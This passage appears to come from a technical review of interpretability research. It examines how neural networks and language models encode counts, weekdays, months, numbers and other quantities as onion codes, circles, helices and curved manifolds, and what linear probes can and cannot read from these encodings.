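The transformer's linear output layer can't by itself explain this difference, because the GRUs have one too. The division network described earlier gives some evidence that such a layer matters, since it had none and a linear probe often read its activations poorly. But a GRU's output layer only has to read one token at a time, and in an onion code the next token due is always the strongest. That token is therefore in roughly linear form, even though the later ones don't have to be.

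The more important difference may be that a recurrent network must carry everything forward in one vector. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (Grant, Goodman and McClelland, 2025) compared architectures on a counting task, in which a network sees up to 20 tokens and must then produce the same number of response tokens. GRUs and a related recurrent design kept a running count in the hidden state. Transformers with one or two layers instead recomputed the count from the earlier tokens at each step.

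*Revisiting associative recall in modern recurrent models* (2025) reports a similar contrast in copying. Transformers learned to copy under a wide range of training settings. Mamba, a newer kind of recurrent model, failed when it was deep and narrow but succeeded when it was shallower and wider with the same number of parameters. A transformer can retrieve each token from its original position, so it has much less need to compress a sequence into one vector.

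Recurrent networks don't always learn a nonlinear code, though. Grant and colleagues found the running count by rotating the hidden state and swapping a subspace. This is the same kind of linear method that failed on the narrow GRUs, but it fitted very well in some of their networks. Those networks had to track only one quantity, while the narrow GRUs had to store a sequence of nine tokens.

### Searching for magnitude codes in transformers

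Csordás and colleagues expected that onion codes could also arise in transformers but did not test this. In their 2026 survey, Lee and colleagues list them only for GRUs.

No obvious architectural barrier would prevent a transformer from using an onion code. The code depends on the ratios between the sizes of its layers, such as 1 to 0.4 to 0.16. Transformers rescale their activation vectors, which preserves these ratios but not a value stored in a vector's overall length. A deep transformer could peel off one token at each network layer.

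The closest experiment on pretrained transformers concerns the overall length of activation vectors. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, Vardhan and Teja (2026) either rotated each activation vector in the middle layers of Pythia-410m or changed its length, moving it equally far in both cases. At one moderate setting, rotation raised the model's loss by 3.76, while changing the length raised it by only 0.70. But changing the length hurt subject–verb agreement more, reducing accuracy from 89.5% to 69.1%, compared with 87.9% under rotation.

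Length therefore matters to this model for at least one kind of grammar, though Vardhan and Teja found different patterns in models that use another rescaling method. Making a vector 20% longer also makes its component along every direction 20% larger, so the damage could come from ordinary linear features and isn't evidence of a magnitude code.

*From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) uses a method that resembles peeling. It modifies the sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks an activation vector into a few directions from a large learned list. The modified version picks the best match, subtracts it, and searches what remains, whereas the usual version picks all the directions in one step. On vision and vision-language models, it found features that the standard tools missed, which the paper describes as nonlinearly accessible. This search would suit an onion code, but it also helps when linear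 features overlap, so we can't conclude from its success that the models store position or anything else as magnitude.

### From a small network to a large one

The GRU experiments show that ordinary training can produce a code that neither a linear probe nor a standard richer one can decode. They don't show how often this happens in large models, because the task suits the code unusually well. The network needs each token once, in a fixed order, and the onion code makes the tokens available in that same order. Csordás and colleagues acknowledge that such a code can't serve as general storage, where any item may be needed at any time. When a language model answers a question about a long text, the fact it will need first is rarely predictable.

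Numerical precision also limits how many layers an onion code can hold. At a factor of 0.4, the ninth token has a scale of about 0.0007, which would be lost to rounding when added to 1 in the 16-bit number format common in large models. The GRUs learned onion codes even in this format, possibly by spreading them over many redundant entries. Nobody knows how many layers such a code could hold.

Csordás and colleagues argue that, because of superposition, large language models may face the same pressure as their narrow GRUs. That is plausible, but the pressure led to a nonlinear code only in networks that could decode it one layer at a time. A network of the same width without feedback learned a linear code.

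## Circular encodings of days, months and numbers

Pretrained language models represent weekdays, months and numbers as points on circles, as the small modular-addition transformer did with its inputs. A linear probe can still identify the day from such a circle, but it can fail on other labels, such as whether a month has 31 days. Which labels it fails on depends on what else the model encodes alongside the circle and where in the model the probe is applied.

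### Features that cannot be split

Two numbers stored side by side do not always make a two-dimensional concept. A model might hold a city's latitude and longitude together, and a researcher could still study each separately. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, by Engels, Michaud and colleagues, defines the cases where such a split is impossible. They treat a feature as a function that assigns a short vector $f$ to some of the inputs. The feature is reducible if a rotation and a shift can divide $f$ into parts $a$ and $b$ that meet either of these conditions:

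- The parts are statistically independent, so that $p(a,b) = p(a)\,p(b)$. Latitude and longitude are the paper's example.
- The feature is a mixture of cases that never occur together, at least one of which needs fewer dimensions. A model that gave each breed of dog its own direction would fit this description.

A feature that no rotation and shift can split is irreducible. Real activations rarely meet either condition exactly, so Engels and colleagues measure how close they come:

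$$S(f) = \min I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon(f) = \max_{v,\,c}\ P\!\left(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{E[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\right).$$

The separability index $S$ is the mutual information between the two parts (how much one reveals about the other), minimized over rotations. The mixture index $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of examples that fit inside a narrow straight band. An irreducible feature has a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$.

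Seven equally common days on a perfect circle pass both tests. A straight line can go through at most two of the seven points, so the mixture index at $\epsilon = 0.1$ is 2/7, or 0.29. One coordinate gives at least 1.95 bits of information about the other at every rotation of the circle, so the separability index is at least 1.95 bits, compared with zero for points spread evenly over a square.

### A search that found few circles

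Engels and colleagues used the directions that sparse autoencoders learn to search for such features without knowing them in advance. An autoencoder tends to learn many similar directions spread around a circle, because representing it with only the two directions needed to span its plane would usually require both to be active at once, which the training penalises. The researchers therefore grouped similar directions into clusters, rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

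In GPT-2-small, researchers divided about 25,000 directions into 1,000 clusters and inspected roughly 500 of the clusters. The most interesting were circles for the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the twentieth century. Ranking all 1,000 clusters by $S \times (1 - M_\epsilon)$ put the days 9th, the months 28th and the years 15th. In Mistral 7B, the researchers inspected about 2,000 of 2,700 clusters and found circles for the days and months again, but no other clear case.

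The search found five circles in about 2,500 inspected clusters. The paper gives four possible reasons for finding so few: the researchers may have failed to recognise some features, the clustering may have missed others, most irreducible features may need more than two dimensions, or irreducible features may be rare. Because the automatic test looked only at planes, the results don't show which of these explanations is correct.

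### Multidimensional but linear

An earlier version of the paper, titled "Not all language model features are linear", set off a debate about the word "linear". Chris Olah joined it, arguing in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that a multidimensional feature can still count as linear. The linear representation hypothesis is that each feature lies along a line and that an activation vector is a sum of a few features. A weekday circle contradicts only the first claim, because the model can still add the circle's contribution to the rest of the vector.

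Engels and colleagues agree that their circles fit the subspace form of the hypothesis and contradict only the strong form. Their probe for finding a circle is itself a linear regression with two outputs, the cosine and sine of the day's angle.

### Moving a day around its circle

To test whether circles in the activations affect what a model does, Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday prompts and 143 of 144 month prompts correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. GPT-2 also has the circles but answered only 8 and 10 correctly, which is close to chance.

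The researchers then edited the activation vector at the token for the day or month. They moved its position on the circle to that of a different day and set the rest of the vector to its average over all prompts. After the edit, the position on the circle was the only information about the day left at that token.

In early layers of both larger models, this edit worked almost as well as copying in the whole activation vector from a prompt about the other day, and usually better than copying the five leading principal components. At layer 8 of Mistral, it raised the new answer's score above the old one's by an average of 2.58. The average was 2.01 with a circle taken from the autoencoder clusters, which the researchers had found without using these prompts. When they also placed points inside and outside the circle, Mistral's answer depended on the point's angle.

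### Seven states or a continuous ring

Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" shifted the activations towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted them towards Tuesday. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, reproduced similar shifts but rejected the interpretation that the circle represents time continuously.

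One experiment measured how far each clock time moved the weekday's activation around the circle in Llama-3.1-8B, using sentences of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The largest shift was 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. If the arc between two neighbouring days represented 24 hours, 11 p.m. should lie about 23° from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size.

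In a more informative causal test, Gupta and colleagues had the model predict an hour after "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". When they moved the activation at "Wednesday" up to halfway towards a neighbouring day, the predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, about a minute. Moving it the same distance along a direction outside the circle, taken from the difference between late and early times, changed the prediction by −1.8 hours towards "early" and +1.1 hours towards "late".

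The two papers agree that the shifts exist but disagree on what they mean. Engels and colleagues plotted the shifts in a different model, at a late layer, and did not test whether they affected its predictions. On the present evidence, Llama stores the time of day almost entirely outside the weekday plane. That plane misses 99.8% of the variation between clock hours, much of which lies along the leading principal component.

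Gupta and colleagues argue that the weekday circle consists of seven separate states. They moved the weekday's activation around the circle at layer 2 and measured the response at layer 28. The response was weak near each day and strong in between, so the output changed in steps. Wurgaft and colleagues had earlier seen a smooth response, but they moved the activations at a late layer, close to the output.

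The strength of this evidence depends on the direction of movement. For movement along the circle, Llama was 3.71 times as sensitive between days as at them, Mistral 6.68 times and GPT-2 XL 1.34 times, but averaged over all directions the ratios were only 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01. Any model that has to switch from one day name to the next should also show some rise along the circle. Gupta and colleagues say it is uncertain whether low sensitivity reliably identifies the activations that a model normally produces.

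Their test on natural text avoids this problem. They took 49,678 web excerpts ending in a weekday and used about two thirds of them for the analysis. The activations for each day were widely scattered, with a typical spread of 0.65 times the circle's radius. They then replaced the final word of each excerpt with each of the other six days and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions. The spread fell to 0.23, leaving seven clear clusters with little between them. Context had mostly shifted all seven days in the same direction, without rotating them.

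However, the excerpts all ended in the name of a day, so this test could not show whether other words fall in the gaps. In Mistral's autoencoder clusters, Engels and colleagues had seen "weekend" between Saturday and Sunday, and "winter" between December and January.

### Numbers on a line and several circles

Numbers have no natural cycle, but models also encode them with circles. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, fine-tuned GPT-2-XL to add numbers up to 260, which it did with 99.7% accuracy. They broke down the outputs of its layers into waves over the number line. Waves with a long period favour numbers near the correct answer, a wave with period 2 favours numbers with the correct parity, and a wave with period 10 favours numbers with the correct last digit.

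The model needs both long and short waves. When Zhou and colleagues removed the waves with periods above about 10 from every layer's output, accuracy fell to 5.9%. When they removed the shorter waves instead, accuracy was 27.1%. The errors also fit this account. Removing the long waves from the feed-forward layers typically produced answers that were wrong by 10, 50 or 100, while removing the short waves from the attention layers produced errors smaller than 6.

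These short waves come from pretraining on text. A GPT-2-XL trained only on addition didn't develop them. It reached 94.4% accuracy, and its wrong answers were often off by one. GPT-2-small reached 54% when trained from scratch, but 100% when the researchers gave it pretrained number embeddings and kept those fixed.

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (2025), Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the encoding of a single number $a$ as a generalised helix. They model its activation vector as a weighted combination of nine functions:

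$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T}\qquad\text{for } T = 2,\ 5,\ 10,\ 100.$$

An ordinary helix is a line and a single circle. Here one line goes with four circles.

To measure how much of the model's behaviour the helix captures, they ran GPT-J on a problem with the wrong number and replaced that number's activation vector with the fitted helix for the right number. The table shows how much this raised the correct answer's score at the best layer, compared with inserting the right number's actual vector or its nine leading principal components.

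| Task | Actual vector | Nine components | Helix | Helix as share of actual vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 86% |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 95% |
| a divided by 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 83% |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 66% |
| a modulo 2 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 113% |
| solve x − a = 0 | 6.70 | 4.77 | 4.56 | 68% |

The helix captures most of what GPT-J uses for addition and subtraction. The principal components do better on three of the other tasks, so the number's vector probably contains structure beyond the helix. As a control, Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted a helix to the numbers in random order and found that it had no causal effect, which supports the result for addition.

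Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the model adds by rotating these circles, as the modular-addition network does. Predicting the inputs of the most important neurons with formulas based on the helix preserved about 75% of the accuracy obtained with the actual inputs. But they could not isolate the step that turns the helices for $a$ and $b$ into the helix for their sum.

### A circle the model does not add with

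*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by adding numbers rather than by rotating halfway around its month circle. It treats August as 8, computes 6 + 8 = 14 with the same machinery it uses for ordinary sums, and then converts 14 to February.

The evidence comes from copying activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues took the subspace that holds the result at layer 18 and copied its contents from "6+8=" into a question about months. The model tended to answer "February", about as reliably as it normally answers such questions. In the opposite direction, activations from the August question made the model complete an unrelated sum with 14 or 114. Copying in this direction produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases and never produced a month.

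The circles involved in the sum have periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, as in decimal arithmetic. Feucht and colleagues found them with linear probes for sines and cosines, trained only on ordinary addition. Steering the activations along the probes' directions changed the answers about months, weekdays and hours as predicted, although the original values had to be exaggerated tenfold. About 0.2% of the layer's neurons, 28 in all, do most of the adding. Silencing them cut accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%.

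This is compatible with the successful interventions of Engels and colleagues, who called their circles the fundamental unit of computation for such problems. Those interventions changed the circle at the token for the day or month, before the addition. They show that similar models read the day from its circle, but not how the models add. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model, so others may add differently.

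They also looked for a circle of answers at the final token, with one position per month, but could not reliably find one until layers 22 to 25. A researcher relying on this probe would have concluded that the model had not yet added anything at layer 18, although the sum was already there as a decimal number. As in Othello, the probe missed the result because it tested for the encoding the researchers expected instead of the one the model used.

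### Labels that a linear probe reads or misses

A linear probe that uses only the plane of a circle can separate only groups of neighbouring points, as in the seven-point calculation earlier. When the code contains several circles and a line, the probe can recover any label that varies in the same way as one of them. The table applies this to ideal versions of the codes described above, with probes that have access to nothing else.

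| Label | Code | Result for a linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Which day or month | one circle | perfect, with one output per value |
| Weekend; winter month | one circle | perfect, because the values are neighbours |
| Month with 31 days | one circle | at most 8 of 12 correct |
| Number above 50 | line | perfect |
| Even number | circle of period 2 | perfect |
| Last digit | circle of period 10 | perfect, with one output per digit |
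| Multiple of 3 | no matching circle | $R^2$ of about 0.002 for numbers from 0 to 99 |

Long and short months mostly alternate, so no single arc of the circle contains all seven long months and no short ones, and a probe that always answers "long" gets 7 of 12 right. Multiples of 3 occur every three numbers. None of the helix's components has that period, so a weighted sum of them can barely distinguish multiples of 3 from other numbers, even though each number's position on the helix identifies it exactly.

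In a real model, the probe can also use the rest of the activation vector, which is usually enough for it to succeed. The seven average weekday vectors of Gupta and colleagues span six dimensions, so a linear probe can learn even an arbitrary label for the days if the smaller differences between the vectors stand out from the noise. The same is probably true for twelve months, or for a hundred numbers in a vector with 4,096 dimensions.

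But such a probe may have memorised a label for each word, as probes do with random control labels. Testing it on new sentences with the same words won't reveal this. For numbers, a researcher can train the probe on some and test it on others. A probe for multiples of 3 may well fail this test if the model encodes numbers only as a helix. Seven days or twelve months are too few to hold any out.

A circular code is therefore unlikely to make a linear probe miss which day or month a text names, as long as the probe reads the right token. When Gupta and colleagues decoded the day from the weekday token itself, accuracy on held-out text was nearly perfect from the earliest layers. At later tokens, accuracy was close to chance at most layers, and the circle shrank to about a tenth of its size.

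Uncertainty about the day is harder to read from the circle. Given sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", Llama's activations stayed close to the direction of one of the two days but moved towards the centre as the odds became more even. With an even split, they were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence gave one day as certain. Within the plane, uncertainty is therefore encoded as distance from the centre, which a linear probe can't read when all seven days are equally common. A probe on the whole vector might still detect it, because words like "sometimes" probably also change the activations in other directions.

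## Continuous quantities on curved manifolds

Language models also use curves to represent quantities that do not repeat, such as the number of characters in a line of text. A linear probe can still easily read a quantity that lies on a curve, and this was true in most of the studies below. Papers on these curves nevertheless often present them as a problem for linear methods.

A linear probe can recover a quantity encoded along a curve as long as the curve keeps advancing in some direction. For example, if each value $t$ from 0 to 90 lies at $(\cos t°, \sin t°)$, the points form a quarter circle. The weighted sum $\sin t° - \cos t°$ rises steadily from −1 to 1, and a linear regression predicts $t$ with an $R^2$ of 0.999. On a full circle, where the ends meet as they do for weekdays, the best $R^2$ is only 0.61.

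### Why a model would bend a line of values

The intrinsic dimension of a manifold is the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. Its embedding dimension is the number of dimensions of activation space it spans. The handrail of a spiral staircase has an intrinsic dimension of one, because height alone determines a point's position on it, and an embedding dimension of three.

Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, explain the bend as a compromise. A model storing a count from 1 to 150 could give every value its own direction, but this would take 150 dimensions. It could instead use a single direction, but each step would have to be larger than the noise, so high counts would need very long vectors. Rescaling every vector to length 1 adds to the problem, because a straight line of values then covers at most half a circle, leaving 150 values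 only about 0.02 apart on average.

Suppose the values instead go once around one circle, twice around a second and three times around a third. The vectors can still have length 1, but the path through these six dimensions is over four times as long, so neighbouring values are about 0.09 apart. (The two ends of this path meet. A model that needed to keep 1 and 150 apart would leave a gap.)

The drawback is some interference between distant values. In this example, the cosine similarity of two values falls from 1 to −0.44 as they move apart, then climbs back to about zero before it falls again. Gurnee and colleagues found such rebounds, which they call ringing, in a real model.

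### Counting the characters in a line

One case study concerns how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by Anthropic, predicts line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model has to compare the length of the next word with the room left on the line, although its input contains neither character counts nor line widths. In one example, the width is 50 characters and the current line has 42. The next word, "aluminum", needs 10 more with its space and full stop, so it doesn't fit, and the model correctly predicts a line break.

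Gurnee and colleagues removed the line breaks from prose and rewrapped it at 28 widths from 15 to 150 characters. They averaged the activation vectors after layer 2 for each character count from 1 to 150. Six directions captured 95% of the variance among these averages, which formed a twisting curve that resembled a helix in the first three directions.

A linear regression nevertheless predicted the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985 after layer 1. If the counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, this would mean a typical error of about 5 characters. A classifier with a separate output for each of the 150 counts also had a typical error of 5, so the bend reduced the one-dimensional probe's accuracy little or not at all.

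Two interventions showed that the model uses the curve. Removing the directions the curve spans raised the model's loss substantially only where the next token was a line break. In the "aluminum" example, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average vector for 42 characters with the average for other counts, and doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model predicted a line break.

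### How several attention heads build the curve

No single attention head could produce this curve from the token embeddings. A head outputs a weighted average of linear functions of its inputs, so it can add little curvature of its own. In the first layer, each important head's output moves along a nearly straight ray as the count grows, but different heads' outputs move over different ranges of the count. If one head's output changes over the first 20 characters and another's changes in a different direction over the next 20, the path of their sum bends at 20.

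The heads time these changes by using the last line break as a default target for their attention. For about the first four tokens of a line, one head attends to the line break and adds to the directions for counts of 5 to 20. Later it spreads its attention over recent tokens. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, its output indicates a count of about 40, adjusted down if the recent tokens are short and up if they are long.

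Other heads switch after different numbers of tokens. Together, five heads in the first layer predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reach 0.97. The second layer's heads refine the first layer's estimate.

This account also predicts a way to disrupt the count. Some of the heads attend to the string "@@" in records of changes to computer code, where it marks a place to start counting. When Gurnee and colleagues inserted "@@" into the "aluminum" example without changing the line's length, the heads attended to it and the model no longer predicted the line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

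### Comparing the count with the line width

The model stores the line width at the line-break tokens and the current count at the latest token, so an attention head has to compare the two. If both quantities lay along single directions, the head's score would be proportional to their product, which grows with either one and has no peak where they match. On a circle, the head can rotate one quantity relative to the other. With count $i$, width $k$ and a fixed angle $\theta$ per character, its score can then be

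$$\cos\big(\theta\,(k - i - \epsilon)\big),$$

which is highest when exactly $\epsilon$ characters remain, whatever the width.

Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do this with the full curve. In the residual stream, the probe directions for counts had cosine similarities of at most about 0.25 with those for widths. After one head's key and query matrices transformed them, each count's direction had a similarity close to 1 with the direction for a slightly larger width.

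This head alone would produce similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters remaining. The model uses several heads with different offsets, and the sum of their outputs separates all the relevant values. These sums again form a curve, this time almost entirely in two dimensions.

Near the end of the network, the model represents the space remaining on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A plane can then separate activations where the word fits from those where it doesn't. A plane fitted to average activations predicted real line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. So the model uses a curved code to make the comparison, but represents the result in a form that a linear probe can read.

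### Why the first probes failed

Gurnee and colleagues started the project with probes and made little progress. Some of their probes targeted a mixture of the current position and the line width, which the model does not represent cleanly. They had not expected the width to appear only at line breaks. They also began with one-dimensional regressions.

The last reason probably mattered least, because a one-dimensional regression predicts the character count very well. The other reasons, a mismatched label and the wrong token, are ordinary causes of a null result. More expressive probes for the same quantities at the same tokens might well have failed too. A tool similar to a sparse autoencoder helped instead, because it found features without labels, and those features suggested which quantities to look for.

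### Indentation, tables and brackets

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for similar curves in three open models. They trained linear probes on 4,000 tokens for each quantity and tested them on another 1,000. The table gives test scores at the best layer, measured as accuracy for the first four quantities and as $R^2$ for the order of magnitude of a number.

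| Quantity | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Column in a table | 98.3% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| Indentation of Python code | 94.3% | 94.7% | 94.4% |
| Row in a table | 74.6% | 82.1% | 80.3% |
| Depth of nested brackets | 53.8% | 52.5% | 57.3% |
| Order of magnitude | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.69 |

Curvature is unlikely to explain the low scores, because the probes for bracket depth were at least 99% accurate on their training data and had overfitted. In Gemma-2-9B, a probe for order of magnitude at a deeper layer had an $R^2$ of 0.99 in training and −2.92 in testing. A researcher who had probed only that layer would have reported a null result, although the quantity was partly readable at layer 0.

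The evidence for curves is also weak. Bassi and Tomar averaged the activations for each value of a quantity and counted the principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance among the averages. For brackets and table columns, one component was enough in the middle and late layers. They describe this as a replication of Haiku's curved manifold, but averages that vary almost entirely along one direction lie close to a straight line.

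For bracket depth in Gemma-2-2B, the averages for depths 2 to 10 pointed in nearly the same direction, and only the average for depth 0 pointed in a clearly different one. The main component may therefore mostly separate tokens outside any bracket from those inside one.

The averages for indentation needed two or three components and those for order of magnitude needed four or five, so neither set lies on a line. But the averages for order of magnitude were in no clear order. Needing several components does not show that they lie on a smooth curve, because scattered points also take up several dimensions.

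Bassi and Tomar also swapped the three leading directions of these averages between tokens with different values. For indentation in Gemma-2-2B, this lowered the probe's accuracy by 49 points, while swapping three random directions changed nothing. The probe therefore depends on those directions. They did not measure the model's output, so it is unknown whether the model also depends on them.

### The mean of a distribution

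*The Shape of Beliefs*, by Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026), provides better evidence of a bend. They gave Llama-3.2-1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's probabilities for the next number closely followed that distribution, so it must have estimated its mean and spread.

They kept the standard deviation at 100, varied the mean from 300 to 700 in steps of 50, and trained a linear probe with one output for each of the nine means. Its accuracy rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, so the mean was again linearly decodable.

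Sarfati and colleagues argue that a single direction is still inadequate. The probe's directions rotate gradually as the mean increases. A probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from a mean of 350 gets worse at distinguishing pairs of higher means the further they are from the training pair.

Neither finding requires a curve, however. A probe with its cut-off between 300 and 350 will put 600 and 650 on the same side even if all the means lie on a straight line. The rotation could also occur with a straight line, because the nine-way probe had no constant terms. If its nine weight vectors were all multiples of one direction, the highest score would always go to one of the two extreme multiples, and the probe could never predict the means in between.

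Their steering experiment is harder to explain unless the manifold is curved. They moved last-layer activations in a straight line from the average activation for a mean of 300 towards the average for a mean of 700. By the time the model's predicted mean reached 500, its predicted spread had become much too large. When they instead followed a smooth curve fitted through the average activations for the intermediate means, the spread stayed close to 100.

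The task itself does not require this. In a model that reproduced normal distributions exactly, the score for the number $x$ would be $-(x-\mu)^2/(2\cdot 100^2)$, plus a constant. Averaging the scores for means of 300 and 700 gives

$$-\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\cdot 100^2} - 2.$$

The −2 does not affect the probabilities, so the result is a normal distribution with mean 500 and the original spread. Since the output layer computes weighted sums, a straight path would have worked in such a model, apart from the effects of rescaling. The bend must therefore come from how Llama approximates these distributions.

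### Steering through ages, temperatures and colours

*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) covers concepts closer to ordinary language. At layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, activations for ages, temperatures and colours formed smooth shapes when plotted along their principal components. Colours lay on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl.

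Bhalla and colleagues then moved activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another. The model's output probabilities changed smoothly and in the expected direction, for example when it had to describe a temperature in words or name a colour from its numerical code.

This is evidence that the model uses these positions, but weaker evidence that the curvature matters, because a straight step between two neighbouring averages could also change the output smoothly if the whole path were straight. (Weekdays were among the concepts too, but Gupta and colleagues found step-like responses at an early layer, which complicates that case.) Bhalla and colleagues place these shapes outside the linear representation hypothesis, but the steering does not test whether a linear probe would fail on them. They call the word "manifold" "partly convention" and "partly hope".

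### A map of the night sky

Positions in the sky are intrinsically two-dimensional, but they lie on a sphere, which spans three dimensions. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for this sphere in seven open models with 32 to 235 billion parameters. They inserted the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is", none of which mentioned coordinates.

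A linear regression predicted each object's three coordinates on the sphere from the eight leading principal components of the activations at the last token. The training data excluded all prompts for the object being tested. At the best layers of six models, the $R^2$ was between 65% and 85%, and the median error was between 12° and 21°. Random guesses would have a median error of 90°, and a typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°. With only eight inputs, the regression could not have memorised the objects.

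So this is another success for a linear probe on a curved manifold, but it depends on the labels. Astronomers usually give a position as a right ascension $\alpha$ (the equivalent of longitude) and a declination $\delta$ (the equivalent of latitude). The regression instead predicted

$$(\sin\delta,\ \cos\delta\,\sin\alpha,\ \cos\delta\,\cos\alpha).$$

A regression on right ascension itself would have met the same wrap-around problem as the one on the hue of cartoon faces.

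Berdnikov and Liokumovich checked whether the models represent the sky as a flat chart of the two angles rather than as a sphere. They tested whether objects' distances along each coordinate of the sphere and the chart explained the distances between their activations. The sphere's coordinates helped explain them, but right ascension, one of the chart's two angles, added nothing. Constellations lie further from the centre than stars, so the shape is not a perfect sphere.

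The map is easy to miss. With general prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be", it almost disappeared from the eight leading components, and even the leading 32 contained only a weak signal.

In the seventh model, gpt-oss-120b, the regression did poorly on the original prompts too. Yet the same model placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true positions when asked directly for coordinates and allowed to reason first. Its poor probe score is therefore weak evidence about what information it contains. The model may retrieve positions only when a question requires them, or it may store them in a form or in directions that the regression didn't cover.

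The other models also produced coordinates that were far more accurate than the probe's estimates. Berdnikov and Liokumovich did not intervene on the map, and its purpose is unknown.

### Where the curves come from

A curve is useful to a model because it is a compromise between keeping values separate and using few dimensions. Two other proposals explain the shapes of representations by the structure of concepts and of text. In *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025), Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley propose that the cosine similarity between representations encodes how close a concept's values are to one another. In *Symmetry in Language Statistics Shapes the Geometry of Model Representations* (2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues trace the shapes to regularities in how often words occur together.

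A simple case shows how such a regularity can produce a curve. Suppose that the values form a ring and that the similarity of any two depends only on the gap between them. In a table of all the similarities, each row is then the previous row shifted by one place. The directions that best summarise any such table are sines and cosines, so a model that keeps only the strongest few places the values on a curve that winds around several circles.

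Gurnee and colleagues use the same mathematics to explain the ringing between character counts. In Haiku, sines and cosines explained at most 10% less of the variance than the best possible choice of the same number of directions.

They also produced ringing in a simulation without text. They placed 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere and had each one attract its six nearest neighbours on either side and repel all the others. The points settled into a rippled curve. In three dimensions, the curve resembled the seam of a baseball, a shape that Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley had found in representations of colours, years and dates.

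These explanations are compatible, but they probably do not apply equally well to every quantity. Years and stars have names, and writers tend to mention neighbouring ones together. Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked about neighbours for this reason, though they leave open how much of their map this tendency explains. A character count never appears in the text, so its curve can't come directly from words that occur together. The need to distinguish 42 characters from 43 is a more plausible cause.

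### A probe that chooses its own labels

An ordinary linear probe predicts one fixed label, such as the year in which a song came out. The Manifold Probe, which Modell (2026) introduces in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, also learns which functions of the year are worth predicting. For activation vectors $x_i$ with known years $z_i$, it looks for a function $f$, weights $w$ and a constant $b$ that minimise

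$$\sum_i \big(f(z_i) - w\cdot x_i - b\big)^2.$$

The function must have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, since otherwise $f = 0$ would be a perfect but useless solution. Penalties discourage large weights and functions that wiggle too much. The probe first finds the most predictable function, then the next most predictable one that is uncorrelated with it, and so on.

A second step finds the direction $u_k$ along which the activations change with each function $f_k$. Adding these up gives an estimate of the manifold:

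$$\phi(z) = u_1 f_1(z) + u_2 f_2(z) + \dots$$

Modell tried the probe on layer 16 of Llama 2-7b, with 17,381 places in the United States and 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. Gurnee and Tegmark, who collected the data, had already shown that linear probes can predict the release years and the places' coordinates.

For release dates, the first function the Manifold Probe found was almost exactly the year, so it added nothing to an ordinary probe, but later functions carried new information. When Modell rotated the first five functions to make them easier to interpret, each was concentrated on particular decades, with an $R^2$ between 0.34 and 0.44 on test data. For places, the best function was more predictable than latitude or longitude, and many of the first 32 functions picked out individual states after rotation.

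He also tested whether the model uses the curve for dates. At the last token of a work's title, he added a large multiple of $\phi(z)$ for some target year and measured how likely the model was to give a release date within two years of the target. The effect was largest at layers 8 and 14, depending on the decade of the work, and disappeared by layer 20. The steering rarely stopped the model from answering with a year, except when the target was in the 1950s.

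The Manifold Probe is still a linear probe, because it reads activations through weighted sums. Like an ordinary probe, it would miss a value stored only as distance from the origin. But it can prevent null results caused by choosing the wrong function of a concept. If weekdays were arranged in a circle, for example, it could find the sine and cosine by itself, whereas a regression on the day's number does badly. If it found nothing despite having enough data, the researcher could conclude that no reasonably smooth function of the concept was linearly readable at that layer and token.

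Modell estimates that the method might need tens of thousands of examples for the largest models, unless the researcher first compresses the activations. It also doesn't help with yes-or-no concepts, such as whether a statement is true. A function of a yes-or-no label can take only two values, so every function the probe could choose is equivalent to the label itself.

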